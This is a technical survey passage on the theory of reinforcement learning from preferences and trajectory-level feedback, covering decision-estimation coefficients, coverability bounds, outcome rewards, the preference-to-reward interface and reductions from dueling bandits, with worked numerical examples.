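In this literature, "provably efficient" often refers to data rather than running time. Chen and colleagues use the phrase in their paper's title, although their algorithm, PbOP, is computationally inefficient. Wu and Sun's PR-LSVI, another algorithm for linear MDPs, runs in polynomial time.

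### Decision-estimation coefficients

The eluder dimension describes a function class but does not account for which policies the learner would want to play. The decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced in 2021, compares the regret of a decision with the information it provides. *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (Fan Chen, Mei and Bai, 2022) applies a generalised version to several learning goals, including learning from preferences.

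With comparisons, a decision is a pair of policies, and an observation consists of two trajectories and the judge's answer. Let M̂ be the learner's current model of the environment and the judge. The learner chooses a probability distribution over pairs to minimise the largest value, over all models M in the class, of

E[regret of the pair under M − γ · (distance between M and M̂)²].

The distance measures how differently the two models predict the observations from that pair, and γ sets how much weight information gets. The coefficient is this minimum for the worst-case M̂. It is small if, for every model M, the learner's pairs either have low regret under M or provide evidence that distinguishes M from M̂.

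If transitions are deterministic, playing a deterministic policy against itself provides no evidence about the judge's rewards, as in a dueling bandit. If that policy is poor under a model M that differs from M̂ only in those rewards, the learner must give some probability to other pairs of policies.

After each round, the learner updates M̂ and solves the problem again. Its regret is at most T times the coefficient plus γ times the total estimation error. For a finite class, that error is of order L = log(number of models). If the coefficient is at most C/γ, the best choice of γ gives regret of order √(C·T·L). With C = 100 and 1,000 models, that is about 26√T, ignoring constant factors.

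Unlike the eluder dimension, the coefficient also yields lower bounds. But solving the minimisation problem can require searching over all policies and models, so the method does not by itself give a fast algorithm. Fan Chen and colleagues also show that two simpler kinds of algorithm, one based on posterior sampling and one on optimism with maximum likelihood, achieve similar regret bounds under similar conditions.

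## When is feedback on whole trajectories much weaker than a reward at every step?

A learner that sees only trajectory comparisons gets feedback once per trajectory instead of after every step, and that feedback is a comparison instead of a number. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) separate these two differences by studying an intermediate case called outcome rewards, where the learner sees one number at the end of each episode and the average of that number is the trajectory's return. They find that getting feedback only at the end of an episode makes learning only slightly harder in some environments and exponentially harder in others. Replacing the number with a comparison changes only a constant that depends on the link. Below, returns lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

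### Coverability

How much weaker late feedback is depends partly on how many different situations the agent can reach. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) measures this with the coverability coefficient, C_cov. Suppose someone who knows the environment picks, for each step, one probability distribution μ over state-action pairs. If a policy reaches a pair with probability 0.9 and μ gives that pair probability 0.3, the ratio is 3. C_cov is the largest such ratio over all pairs, policies and steps, when μ is chosen to make that largest ratio as small as possible.

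Xie and colleagues prove that C_cov can be calculated more easily. Each step has a sum, over all state-action pairs, of the highest probability with which any policy reaches that pair at that step. C_cov is the largest of these H sums.

For example, suppose a robot turns left or right. Left leads to the kitchen with probability 0.9 and to the hall otherwise, while right leads to each with probability 0.5. The robot has two actions available in each room. It can reach the kitchen with probability at most 0.9 and the hall with probability at most 0.5, so the sum for the second step is 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.8. The sum for the first step is 2, so C_cov is the larger of the two, 2.8.

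Now suppose the robot sees the kitchen as one of a million equally likely camera images. Each image counts as a separate state, but the robot reaches each one with probability at most 0.9 in a million. Together they still contribute 0.9, so the sum is still 2.8. C_cov is large when the agent can choose among many different destinations. With 1,000 doors that each lead to a different room, C_cov is at least 1,000.

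With a reward at every step, Xie and colleagues show that an existing optimistic algorithm, GOLF, has regret of order H√(C_cov·T·log|F|) over T episodes, where F is the class of candidate value functions. GOLF therefore finds a policy within ε of the best after about H²·C_cov·log|F|/ε² episodes. Unlike the eluder dimension, C_cov depends on the environment and not the function class, so the bound requires no special structure in the rewards.

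### Fitting values and rewards together

GOLF judges a candidate Q-function f by its Bellman errors, the gaps between f(sₕ, aₕ) and the reward plus the highest value of f in the next state. A learner with outcome rewards can't calculate them, so Chen, Jia and colleagues use a candidate reward model R in place of the observed rewards. Their algorithm chooses f and R together to maximise

λ·f(s₁) − L_B(f, R) − L_R(R).

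Here f(s₁) is the value f predicts for the start of the episode, and λ sets how strongly the algorithm favours optimistic predictions. L_R is the sum of the squared differences between the returns R predicts and the observed outcomes. L_B is the sum of the squared Bellman errors of f, computed using the rewards from R.

Random transitions produce Bellman errors even when f and R are correct. L_B therefore subtracts the smallest loss that any function in a separate helper class achieves. For this to work, the helper class must contain, for every candidate f and R, the reward plus the expected value of the next state, a condition called Bellman completeness. The true Q-function and rewards must also be among the candidates.

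In each iteration, the learner takes the policy π that is best according to f and runs H episodes. In episode h, it follows π for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest. A reward model can predict the total reward of a trajectory correctly even when its predictions for individual steps are wrong. For example, if it overestimates one step by 0.2 and underestimates the next by 0.2, the errors cancel in every trajectory that contains both steps. Switching to the reference policy at different points can expose such errors, because episodes that switch after step h differ from those that switch after step h − 1 only from step h onwards.

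The proof uses this to split the error in a trajectory's predicted return into H parts. Each part depends only on one state, the action taken there and the next state, and the mixed episodes bound its square. The learner therefore has to cover state-action pairs rather than whole trajectories.

The sample complexity follows from adding up the shortfalls of the policies π. The true Q-function and rewards are among the candidates, so a chosen f can predict a value below V⋆ only to the extent that noise makes the true pair fit worse. If π then falls short of V⋆, it must have run into errors in f or R. Over T iterations, the total shortfall is at most of order

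T·H·κ/λ + λ·H·C_cov,

ignoring logarithms. κ measures the size of the function classes and is of order d for classes with d parameters. The first term allows for noise in the fit, and the second for errors at pairs the learner has rarely visited. Choosing λ = √(Tκ/C_cov) balances them and gives H√(C_cov·κ·T). The average shortfall falls below ε once T is of order C_cov·d·H²/ε². Since each iteration takes H episodes, the sample complexity is of order

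C_cov·d·H³/ε².

This is H times as many episodes as GOLF needs. With C_cov = 20, d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 20 million episodes instead of 2 million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

The result does not give √T regret, because all but one of the episodes in each iteration end with the reference policy, which may be poor. Exploring first and then playing the learned policy gives regret of order T^(2/3), as in the earlier calculation.

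### Why not fit the reward first?

A simpler learner would fit a reward model to the outcomes, then run a standard optimistic algorithm as if the model's rewards were real. Chen, Jia and colleagues construct a two-step problem in which this never finds the best policy. The first action has no effect. At the second step, the agent chooses x or y, and the learner considers two reward models:

| Reward model | Step 1 | Step 2, action x | Step 2, action y | Return with x | Return with y |
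|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Action x is better by 0.01. Both models predict the same return for y, so they fit equally well until the learner tries x. Suppose the learner chooses the false model and then checks four candidate Q-functions against the false rewards. The last column shows the squared error that each episode with y adds.

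| Candidate | Value at start | Value of x | Value of y | Squared error per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ (true) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Q₂ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Q₃ | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.04 |
| Q₄ | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0 |

Like GOLF, the learner discards candidates whose total error exceeds a threshold, then follows the remaining one with the highest value at the start. Q₁ and Q₂ are the only candidates that recommend x. But Q₃ never has a larger error than either of them, so it remains for as long as they do, and it has a higher starting value. Once Q₃ is gone, only Q₄ is left, and it also recommends y. The learner plays y forever and loses 0.01 in every episode. (The printed proof gives Q₂ an error of 0.0785 instead of 0.04, but the conclusion is the same.)

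Joint fitting avoids the trap because it is optimistic about the rewards too. Q₃ has an error of 0.04 per episode under either reward model, so after about 5λ episodes with y its penalty outweighs its higher starting value. The learner then prefers Q₁ with the true rewards to Q₄ with the false rewards, because Q₁ predicts 0.40 and fits perfectly, while Q₄ predicts 0.39. So it tries x, and the outcomes begin to favour the true model.

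Fitting the reward first does work if the data already cover the alternatives. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study offline learning, where the learner gets a fixed set of n trajectories labelled with their returns. They fit a reward model by least squares and prove that its error in the value of any policy π is at most of order

√(H³·C(π)·log|R|/n),

where |R| is the number of candidate reward models. C(π) is the largest ratio between the probability that π visits a state-action pair at some step and the frequency of that pair in the data source. In the two-step problem, C(π) is infinite for the best policy if the data never include x.

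This condition is much weaker than covering every trajectory. Suppose an environment has 20 steps with one state at each, and the data come from an agent that picks between two actions by coin flip. Each action appears half the time at every step, so C(π) is at most 2, but any particular sequence of 20 actions appears in only about one in a million trajectories. Jia and colleagues extend this approach to data labelled with comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.

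### Replacing numbers with comparisons

To learn from comparisons, the online algorithm runs the same mixed episodes but must pair each with an episode of the reference policy and fit the reward model by logistic regression instead of least squares. Chen, Jia and colleagues assume that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ with probability σ(β(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))), where σ is the logistic link and β sets how reliable the judge is.

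The other change is that the algorithm's optimistic step maximises the predicted advantage over the reference policy, which is f(s₁) minus that policy's average return under R. Comparisons don't reveal the absolute level of returns, so adding a constant to every return could raise the predicted value without worsening the fit. The subtraction cancels any such constant.

The number of episodes is again of order C_cov·d·H³/ε² if β is fixed. Inverting the link magnifies squared errors by a factor of at most 1/α², where α is the minimum slope of x ↦ σ(βx), and the rest of the proof hardly changes. Written out, the order is

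C_cov·d·H³/(α²ε²).

The theorem treats 1/α² as a constant, but its value is about 26 for β = 1 and about 900 for β = 5. Since one policy in every pair is the reference, the theorem again gives a guarantee on the final policy, not a √T regret bound.

PbOP, the earlier algorithm for general preference classes, has √T preference regret, but its bound depends on the eluder dimension of a class of functions on trajectory pairs. The newer bound has no such term, so it can remain small when the rewards are complicated but the environment has few distinct reachable situations.

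### Deterministic transitions

If transitions are deterministic, the learner needs neither a reward model nor a helper class. The reward for a step equals Q(sₕ, aₕ) − V(sₕ₊₁), where V(sₕ₊₁) is the value of the next state under the best policy. Adding these differences along a trajectory gives its return, so the learner can use any candidate Q-function to predict returns and fit it to the observed outcomes.

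This identity fails when transitions are random. Suppose an action earns no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. Its Q-value is 0.5, so the difference Q − V is −0.5 if the next state is worth 1 and 0.5 if it is worth 0, whereas the true reward is 0. A learner that fitted Q-functions in this way would penalise the correct one for the randomness of the transitions.

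For deterministic transitions, Chen, Jia and colleagues choose the candidate that maximises λ·f(s₁) minus its squared prediction errors. This single maximisation replaces the nested optimisation in L_B, is easier to implement, and does not require Bellman completeness. When the starting state is fixed, the bound on the number of episodes is of order C_cov·H⁴·log|F|/ε², one more factor of H than in the general bound.

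But here every episode follows the current best guess from start to finish, so the same analysis bounds regret. With numerical outcomes and one episode per round, regret is of order H²√(C_cov·T·log|F|). The paper does not extend this simpler version to comparisons.

### An exponential gap

When C_cov is large, a learner with per-step rewards can still succeed if the rewards have a simple form. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that this may not help a learner that sees only returns. Their example has two steps and known, deterministic transitions. The actions are N unit vectors in d dimensions, and one of them, v, is the unknown best action. Taking action a at the first step leads to a state that is also labelled a, and the second action has no effect. If x = a·v is the similarity between the chosen action and the best one, the rewards are

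- step 1: [1 + x + max(x − b, 0)]/3
- step 2: [1 − x]/3.

The threshold b is high enough that only v itself exceeds it. With b = 2/3, the rewards are as follows.

| Similarity to v | Step 1 | Step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 0.667 |
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.133 | 0.667 |
| 1 (the action is v) | 0.778 | 0 | 0.778 |

A learner that sees both rewards can use the second to tell how close its action is to v. That reward is linear in the unknown vector, so standard linear bandit methods find a policy within ε of the best in about d²/ε² episodes. The linear parts of the two rewards cancel in the return, so every action except v has the same average return. A learner that sees only the return therefore rules out just one candidate with each failed attempt.

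About 1.5^(d/2) sufficiently different vectors fit into d dimensions, so the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with d. For d = 100, there are about 640 million candidates, whereas d²/ε² is a million for ε = 0.1. Comparisons don't help, because the judge's answer is a fair coin flip unless exactly one of the two trajectories starts with v.

Each reward is easy to learn on its own, because both are generalised linear functions. They apply a known increasing or decreasing function, with slope always between 1/3 and 2/3 in size, to a linear score. Their sum is a constant plus a ReLU function with a threshold. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that finding a nearly optimal action for one-layer ReLU networks can take on the order of (1/ε)^(d−2) samples. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) proves an exponential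 lower bound for ReLU rewards with a threshold.

These problems are hard because of the threshold. The single ReLU neuron in the earlier discussion of the eluder dimension has no threshold, so about half of all directions give a positive reward, and a learner soon finds one it can improve on.

Linear rewards can't produce this gap. If each step's reward is linear in known features, the return is linear in the combined features. Linear parts may cancel, but whatever remains is linear. Without the ReLU term, every action in the example would return exactly 2/3. When a linear return is higher for one action, actions with similar features share part of the increase, so the learner can approach the best action gradually. This is why LPbRL and RTPQ avoid bounds exponential in d.

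The example is consistent with the coverability bound. The agent can reach any of the N second-step states with certainty, so C_cov is at least N and that bound is exponential too. Feedback on whole trajectories adds only a factor of H to the bound if the environment has few distinct situations. It can be far more harmful if the learner relies on the form of the rewards to generalise across a very large number of actions.

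### The exact cost with a fixed dataset

For offline learning, Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine how the number of trajectories depends on H. They allow rewards up to 1 at each step, so returns lie between 0 and H. Their algorithm, OPAC, needs on the order of

H⁴·C(π⋆)/ε²

trajectories, where π⋆ is the best policy. They also prove that some problems require H⁴/ε² trajectories even when C(π⋆) is at most 2. With per-step rewards, the known lower bound is of order H³/ε². For H = 10 and ε = 1, these are 10,000 and 1,000 trajectories, ignoring constants.

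The hard case is a chain with one state per step and two actions, so there are no transitions to learn. A rough calculation gives the H⁴. A trajectory's label may be so noisy that it is always either 0 or H, so the learner needs n labels to estimate one action's effect to within about H/√n. Wrong choices at all H steps can then reduce the total reward by H²/√n, which is below ε once n exceeds H⁴/ε². If the learner saw the reward at each step of this chain, the errors would be about 1/√n per step, and H²/ε² trajectories would be enough. The H³/ε² bound for per-step rewards comes from harder environments.

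OPAC fits a Q-function and a reward model together, choosing the pair that is least favourable to the current policy relative to the behaviour in the data. This pessimism keeps it from relying on high value estimates that the data don't support. The data therefore need to cover only the best policy, whereas the guarantee for fitting the reward first requires them to cover every policy the learner might output.

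For comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, Ren and Xie obtain the same dependence on H and C(π⋆), multiplied by constants that depend on the link function over returns from 0 to H. These constants can be very large for long episodes because the logistic link flattens out.

All of these offline guarantees assume that a trajectory's value is the sum of its rewards. Suppose instead that each step offers two actions, one of which succeeds, and that a trajectory is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. If the data come from random actions, on average only one trajectory in 2^H is labeled 1, and the rest are labeled 0. Ren and Xie prove that any offline learner may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even with deterministic transitions and C(π⋆) at most 2. For H = 20, their bound requires at least 262,144 trajectories to reduce the expected loss to 1/8. If the data recorded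 which steps succeeded, a few dozen trajectories would be enough to identify the right action at every step.

They also give conditions under which learning remains feasible for goals other than a sum. One condition is that different per-step rewards lead to noticeably different outcomes. They measure this by the largest possible ratio of the squared differences in per-step rewards to the squared difference in outcomes, both averaged over the data. In the all-success example, this ratio is at least H·2^(H−1), or about 10 million for H = 20.

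A small ratio is sufficient for OPAC to find a good policy, but not necessary. When the return is an ordinary sum of rewards, moving 0.1 of reward from one step to the next can leave every return unchanged. The ratio is then infinite if the reward functions before and after the move are both candidates. OPAC can still find a good policy, because every policy has the same value under both functions.

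## Can an ordinary reward-based algorithm be reused?

LPbRL, PbOP and RTPQ are designed to learn from comparisons, but most reinforcement learning algorithms require rewards. Wang and colleagues show how to reuse a reward-based algorithm by placing a translator between it and the judge. The translator uses the judge's comparisons to estimate each reward the algorithm needs. This approach can find a good final policy, but it does not guarantee low regret.

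### The preference-to-reward interface

The translator is called the Preference-to-Reward interface (P2R). It starts with a class of candidate reward functions that contains the true one, and it must know the link, since otherwise the best policy may be impossible to identify. P2R runs a random policy once and stores the resulting trajectory τ₀ as a reference. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, P2R follows these steps:

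1. If τ already has a label, return the same label again.
2. Otherwise, compute r(τ) − r(τ₀) for every surviving candidate r. If the largest and smallest values are less than 2ε₀ apart, return any one of them without asking the judge.
3. If they are further apart, ask the judge to compare τ with τ₀ m times. Find the return difference at which the link gives the observed win rate, and use it as the label.
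4. Add up each candidate's squared errors on all the labels that came from the judge. Discard the candidates whose total exceeds β = ε₀²/4, then return the new label.

Suppose ε₀ = 0.1, three candidates remain, and the algorithm requests labels for trajectories A, B and C in that order. The table lists each candidate's value of r(τ) − r(τ₀).

| Trajectory | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | P2R's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
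| A | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | returns 0.35 without asking |
| B | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.48 | asks, returns 0.49, discards r₂ |
| C | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | returns 0.20 without asking |

The judge prefers B to τ₀ in 62% of comparisons, which implies a reward difference of ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49, under the logistic link. Candidate r₂ is off by 0.39, so its squared error of 0.15 far exceeds the limit of 0.0025 and rules it out. The remaining candidates nearly agree about C, so the judge doesn't have to look at it.

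Most reward-based algorithms need a reward after every step. For these, P2R applies the same procedure to single state-action pairs, and the judge compares each step with a reference step. If the judge can compare only whole trajectories, the algorithm must be able to learn from a single number per episode.

### Robustness to reward errors

P2R's labels are approximate, so the algorithm that uses them has to tolerate errors. Wang and colleagues call an algorithm g(ε)-robust if it still finds a policy within ε of the best, in the same number of episodes, when every label is off by up to g(ε).

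Any tabular algorithm is ε/(4H)-robust if it is run with a target accuracy of ε/2. Reward errors of at most ε/(4H) per step change the value of any policy by at most ε/4. The learned policy is within ε/2 of the best under the wrong rewards, and switching to the true rewards changes the values of the learned and best policies by at most ε/4 each, so the learned policy is within ε of the best. With H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the algorithm tolerates an error of 0.0025 in each step's reward.

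Wang and colleagues also give a conversion that works for any algorithm. It replaces each reward r with a random reward of 2H or −2H that has mean r. A small error in r then slightly changes the probabilities of the two outcomes, but not their values. If the algorithm needs C episodes and each label is off by at most 1/C, the errors at most triple its chance of failure. But an algorithm that needs ten million episodes would need labels accurate to within one ten-millionth, which requires a huge number of comparisons.

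### Why P2R needs a limited number of comparisons

Let d_R be the eluder dimension, at scale ε₀, of the candidate reward functions after adding an arbitrary constant to each. The constant is there because comparisons don't reveal the absolute level of returns. With ε₀ = g(ε)/2, Wang and colleagues prove that P2R lets a g(ε)-robust algorithm find a policy within ε of the best in its usual number of episodes, using on the order of

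d_R²/(α²g(ε)²)

comparisons, up to logarithms.

The proof sets m to about d_R/(α²ε₀²), up to logarithmic factors. Hoeffding's inequality then implies that, with high probability, every label from the judge is within ε₀/(4√d_R) of its true value.

When P2R queries a new trajectory, two surviving candidates differ on it by at least 2ε₀, so at least one of them is wrong by ε₀ or more. Because that candidate has survived, the root of its summed squared errors on the earlier labels is at most √β = ε₀/2. For up to d_R labels, errors in the labels add at most ε₀/4. The candidate is therefore close to the true reward on all the earlier trajectories but not on the new one, so the new trajectory is ε₀-independent of the earlier ones. By the definition of the eluder dimension, this can happen at most d_R times. Multiplying by m gives the bound on comparisons.

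P2R never rules out the true reward, because that reward's squared errors on at most d_R labels add up to no more than ε₀²/16, which is below β. So when P2R returns a label without asking, the label differs from the true value by less than 2ε₀ = g(ε), an error the algorithm can tolerate. All labels are measured relative to the reference, which shifts every policy's value equally and so doesn't change their ranking.

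Adding a constant to the candidates barely changes the eluder dimension if rewards are linear in d features, because the constant acts as one more feature. For general classes, it can increase the dimension greatly. Suppose there are 100 candidates, and candidate i gives every trajectory 10i points, plus one extra point for trajectory i. A learner that saw returns could identify the candidate from a single trajectory, and the eluder dimension is at most 2. Comparisons cancel the 10i points, so the learner must search for the trajectory with the extra point, and the dimension rises to at least 99. Wang and colleagues prove that the dimension increases by at most a factor of order H√D/ε₀, where D is the original dimension at scale ε₀/2.

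### Is the extra cost small?

Wang and colleagues' claim that learning from preferences is little or no harder than learning from rewards holds for the number of episodes, but not always for the number of comparisons. Their tabular example uses UCBVI-BF, an optimistic algorithm that Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues published in 2017. It needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes, and P2R adds H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons of single steps.

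Take S = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm needs 10 million episodes and 10⁸/α² comparisons. Rewards for single steps lie between 0 and 1, so α is about 0.197 under the logistic link, and the number of comparisons is about 2.6 billion. The ratio of comparisons to episodes is

SA/(α²H),

or about 260 in this case. The judge has less work than the agent only if episodes last longer than about 2,600 steps.

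Many of these comparisons are avoidable in tabular problems, where a label for one state-action pair gives no information about any other. P2R therefore has to query every pair that the agent reaches. If it stored the labels in a table, each label would need an accuracy of about g(ε) instead of g(ε)/√(SA), which would reduce the number of comparisons to order H²SA/(α²ε²). In the example, that is 26 million comparisons, or 2.6 per episode.

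P2R is much more useful when rewards are simpler than transitions. Suppose the environment has 10,000 states, but rewards are linear in three known features, so d_R is about 4. The number of states then affects only the number of episodes. UCBVI-BF needs 5 billion episodes, while P2R needs only about 4 million comparisons.

An alternative to P2R is to ask the judge about every step of every episode. Under the linear link, this needs no translator. A new step with reward r beats the reference, with reward r₀, with probability (1 + r − r₀)/2, so twice the judge's answer minus 1 has mean r − r₀ and can be used as a noisy reward. In the first example, this takes 100 million comparisons, while P2R's bound under this link is 400 million because α = 1/2. Under the logistic link, single answers have the wrong mean, and maximising their sum can favour the wrong policy. Wang and colleagues object that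 asking about every step makes the judge's workload grow with the number of episodes and forces training to pause constantly. P2R needs at most d_R batches of questions. It also avoids the exploration problem of fitting a complete reward function beforehand, because the reward-based algorithm directs exploration.

### Larger environments and whole trajectories

The table gives the bounds for three reward-based algorithms, without constants and logarithms.

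| Algorithm | What the judge compares | Episodes | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI-BF | Single steps | H³SA/ε² | H²S²A²/(α²ε²) |
| GOLF | Single steps | d_BE·H⁴·log\|F\|/ε² | d_BE·d_R²·H²/(α²ε²) |
| OMLE | Whole trajectories | H²·d_P·log\|P\|/ε² + H·d_R/ε | d_R³/(α²ε²) |

GOLF tolerates errors of order ε/(H√d_BE), where d_BE is the Bellman eluder dimension. Its class of candidate value functions is F. If d_BE, d_R, log|F| and H all equal 10 and ε = 0.1, the bounds are 100 million episodes and, for the logistic link, about 260 million comparisons.

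Optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE) keeps every transition model that explains the observed trajectories nearly as well as the best one, then follows the policy with the highest value under any of them. P is the class of transition models, and d_P measures how hard P is to explore. The row assumes that OMLE explores with one policy per iteration, and it ignores the difference between d_R and the dimension before adding the constant. OMLE also works in some environments where the agent sees only part of the state.

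The factor 1/α² is much larger for whole trajectories. With H = 10 and the logistic link, it is about 490 million if returns range from 0 to 10, compared with 26 for single steps.

Wang and colleagues blame the factor d_R³ on treating OMLE as a black box. Their modified version, P-OMLE, fits the reward model directly to the judge's answers, with one comparison against τ₀ in each iteration. It needs on the order of

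H²·d_P·log|P|/ε² + H²·d_R·log|R|/(α²ε²)

comparisons, where R is the class of reward functions. The dependence on d_R falls from cubic to linear, but H² now appears in the reward term. If d_R, log|R| and H are all 10, that term is ten times larger than P2R's whole bound. The proof needs H² only in a separate term of order H²/ε², and moving it there makes the reward term ten times smaller than P2R's bound. However, the judge must now answer a question in every iteration, so the number of comparisons also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn.

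### Ranking several trajectories at once

A judge who ranks K trajectories gives more information than one who compares two. Wang and colleagues analyse such rankings with the Plackett–Luce model, in which the judge picks a favourite trajectory, then a favourite from the rest, and so on. At each stage, the judge picks τ with probability proportional to exp(η·r(τ)), where η sets how reliable the judge is. For K = 2, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

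Under Plackett–Luce, non-overlapping pairs within a ranking behave like independent comparisons. With K = 10, P2R can therefore submit five copies of τ and five copies of τ₀ and get five independent comparisons from one ranking. For small K, this method reduces the number of queries by a factor of about K/2. The 2.6 billion comparisons in the tabular example become about 520 million rankings when K = 10.

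Wang and colleagues doubt that this saving is real, because a person is unlikely to rank identical copies independently. If τ beats τ₀ 73% of the time, then under the model all five pairs agree in only 21% of rankings. In the rest, the judge would place τ above τ₀ in some pairs and below it in others. A real person would presumably give the same answer for all five. P2R has a similar problem, since it shows the judge the same two recordings m times and treats the answers as independent. Asking different people could help, but only if they share a reward function.

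### Why low regret does not follow

P2R's guarantee covers only the policy it returns at the end. Rerunning the reference policy for every comparison would make regret grow linearly. P2R avoids these extra episodes by reusing a recording of τ₀, but the learner then plays only one policy at a time, which is a different problem from choosing two good policies in every round.

Even the regret of that single policy can grow linearly, because the errors in the labels don't shrink over time. If these errors leave the learned policy ε worse than the best one, the learner loses ε in every later episode. For UCBVI-BF to have regret of order √T over T episodes, ε must shrink as √(H³SA/T). P2R then needs T·SA/(α²H) comparisons, which is again about 260 per episode in the tabular example. P-OMLE, by contrast, has regret of order √T for its one changing policy and makes only one comparison per iteration.

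Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, argue that a deployed system that offers people two options needs two good policies, because users want both options to be good. They therefore study how to convert algorithms with low regret on numerical feedback into algorithms with low regret over both policies.

### Why a single algorithm should not play both sides

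A simple conversion treats each pair of policies as one policy in a larger environment. A state in this environment is a pair of states, an action is a pair of actions, and the reward is the difference between the two returns. The judge's answer is then ordinary feedback on that reward.

The earlier discussion of LPbRL noted that a learner of this kind settles on playing the best policy against the worst. Kausik and colleagues prove that this happens with every algorithm whose regret in the larger environment grows more slowly than T, unless all policies have the same value. If V_min is the value of the worst policy, a round's shortfall in the larger environment is

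[V⋆ − V(πₜ)] + [V(πₜ′) − V_min].

Neither part can be negative, so πₜ has to approach the best policy and πₜ′ the worst. The regret over both policies is at least T(V⋆ − V_min) minus the algorithm's regret in the larger environment. This lower bound rises as the algorithm does better in the larger environment. If V⋆ = 0.9 and V_min = 0.1, an algorithm with regret 1,000 in the larger environment after 10,000 rounds has regret of at least 7,000 over both policies.

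Some black-box conversions are still possible. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) gives three for dueling bandits. In one, Sparring, two copies of a bandit algorithm each choose an option, and each copy gets a reward of 1 if its option wins. Ailon and colleagues prove regret bounds for the other two but only conjecture one for Sparring, which performed best in their experiments. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) uses two bandit learners in this way to transfer many results from ordinary bandits to dueling bandits.

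Two copies succeed where one fails because they have opposite goals. Let a⋆ be the best option, and let W(a, b) be the probability that a beats b. If the copies choose aₜ and bₜ, their shortfalls against a⋆ are W(a⋆, bₜ) − W(aₜ, bₜ) and W(a⋆, aₜ) − W(bₜ, aₜ). Since W(aₜ, bₜ) + W(bₜ, aₜ) = 1, they add up to

W(a⋆, aₜ) + W(a⋆, bₜ) − 1,

which is exactly the preference regret of the round. If both copies have low regret, so does the pair. However, each copy's rewards change as the other one learns, so its guarantee has to hold for changing rewards. In a decision process, each copy must also learn from one win or loss per episode. Wang and colleagues use this approach to find a von Neumann winner when the judge looks only at final states.

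### Reusing the confidence sets

Kausik and colleagues keep an optimistic algorithm's confidence sets but replace its rule for choosing policies. The confidence sets contain the models of the transitions and rewards that fit the data so far. A policy is a candidate if it is the best under at least one of these models. For each pair of candidates, the learner calculates how much their difference in value varies across the models, then plays the pair with the largest variation.

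Suppose two models remain, and the first is correct.

| Policy | Value under model 1 | Value under model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 |

A is best under model 1 and B under model 2, while C is never best. The learner therefore plays A against B, which adds 0.1 to the regret. The simple conversion would settle on A against C and lose 0.6 in every round.

The proof follows LPbRL's, with the models' disagreement in place of the width. Each played policy is the best under some surviving model, so its true shortfall relative to π⋆ is at most the models' disagreement about that policy and π⋆. This is no larger than their disagreement about the two policies played. The round therefore adds at most twice the disagreement about the played pair to the regret, which is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 in the example.

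To bound the sum of the disagreements, Kausik and colleagues assume that the true model stays in the confidence set and that the other surviving models' errors, summed over the policies played, grow slowly. Optimistic algorithms usually need such a result for their regret bounds, so it can often be reused. A second version of the conversion works for algorithms that add exploration bonuses instead of keeping confidence sets. Both versions have to search over pairs of policies, so a fast reward-based algorithm doesn't necessarily give a fast algorithm for comparisons.

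### Judges with hidden internal states

Kausik and colleagues apply this conversion to judges whose reactions depend on partially observed reward-states. At each step, the judge has an internal state that the agent never sees, such as growing frustration with a confusing text. This state can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the reward depends on the internal state, the visible state, and the action. The judge may also give feedback at several steps instead of only at the end.

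The analysis assumes that the visible trajectory determines the internal state. If the judge gives feedback at p of the H steps, the regret is of order

(pS√(HA) + Σ √(d_E·d_C))·√T,

where the sum runs over the steps with feedback, and d_E and d_C are the eluder and covering dimensions of the reward class at that step. (The paper halves this regret in its main text.) With S = 10, A = 2, H = 5, one comparison at the end and both dimensions equal to 10, this is about 42√T. LPbRL's bound for the same case was 864√T, also without constants and with 1/α taken as 1. The newer proof keeps errors in the transitions separate from errors in the rewards, so they don't multiply.

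For general reward classes, this formula needs a correction. According to a lemma in the paper's 2024 preprint, moving from single trajectories to differences between two trajectories increases the eluder dimension by a factor of at most 9. The proof uses the inequality a² + b² ≤ 2(a + b)², which is false when a = −b ≠ 0. The lemma itself is also false, since the dimension rises from at most 2 to at least 99 in the earlier example with 100 candidates. The regret bound still holds if d_E and d_C are measured for differences between trajectories, which changes little for linear rewards.

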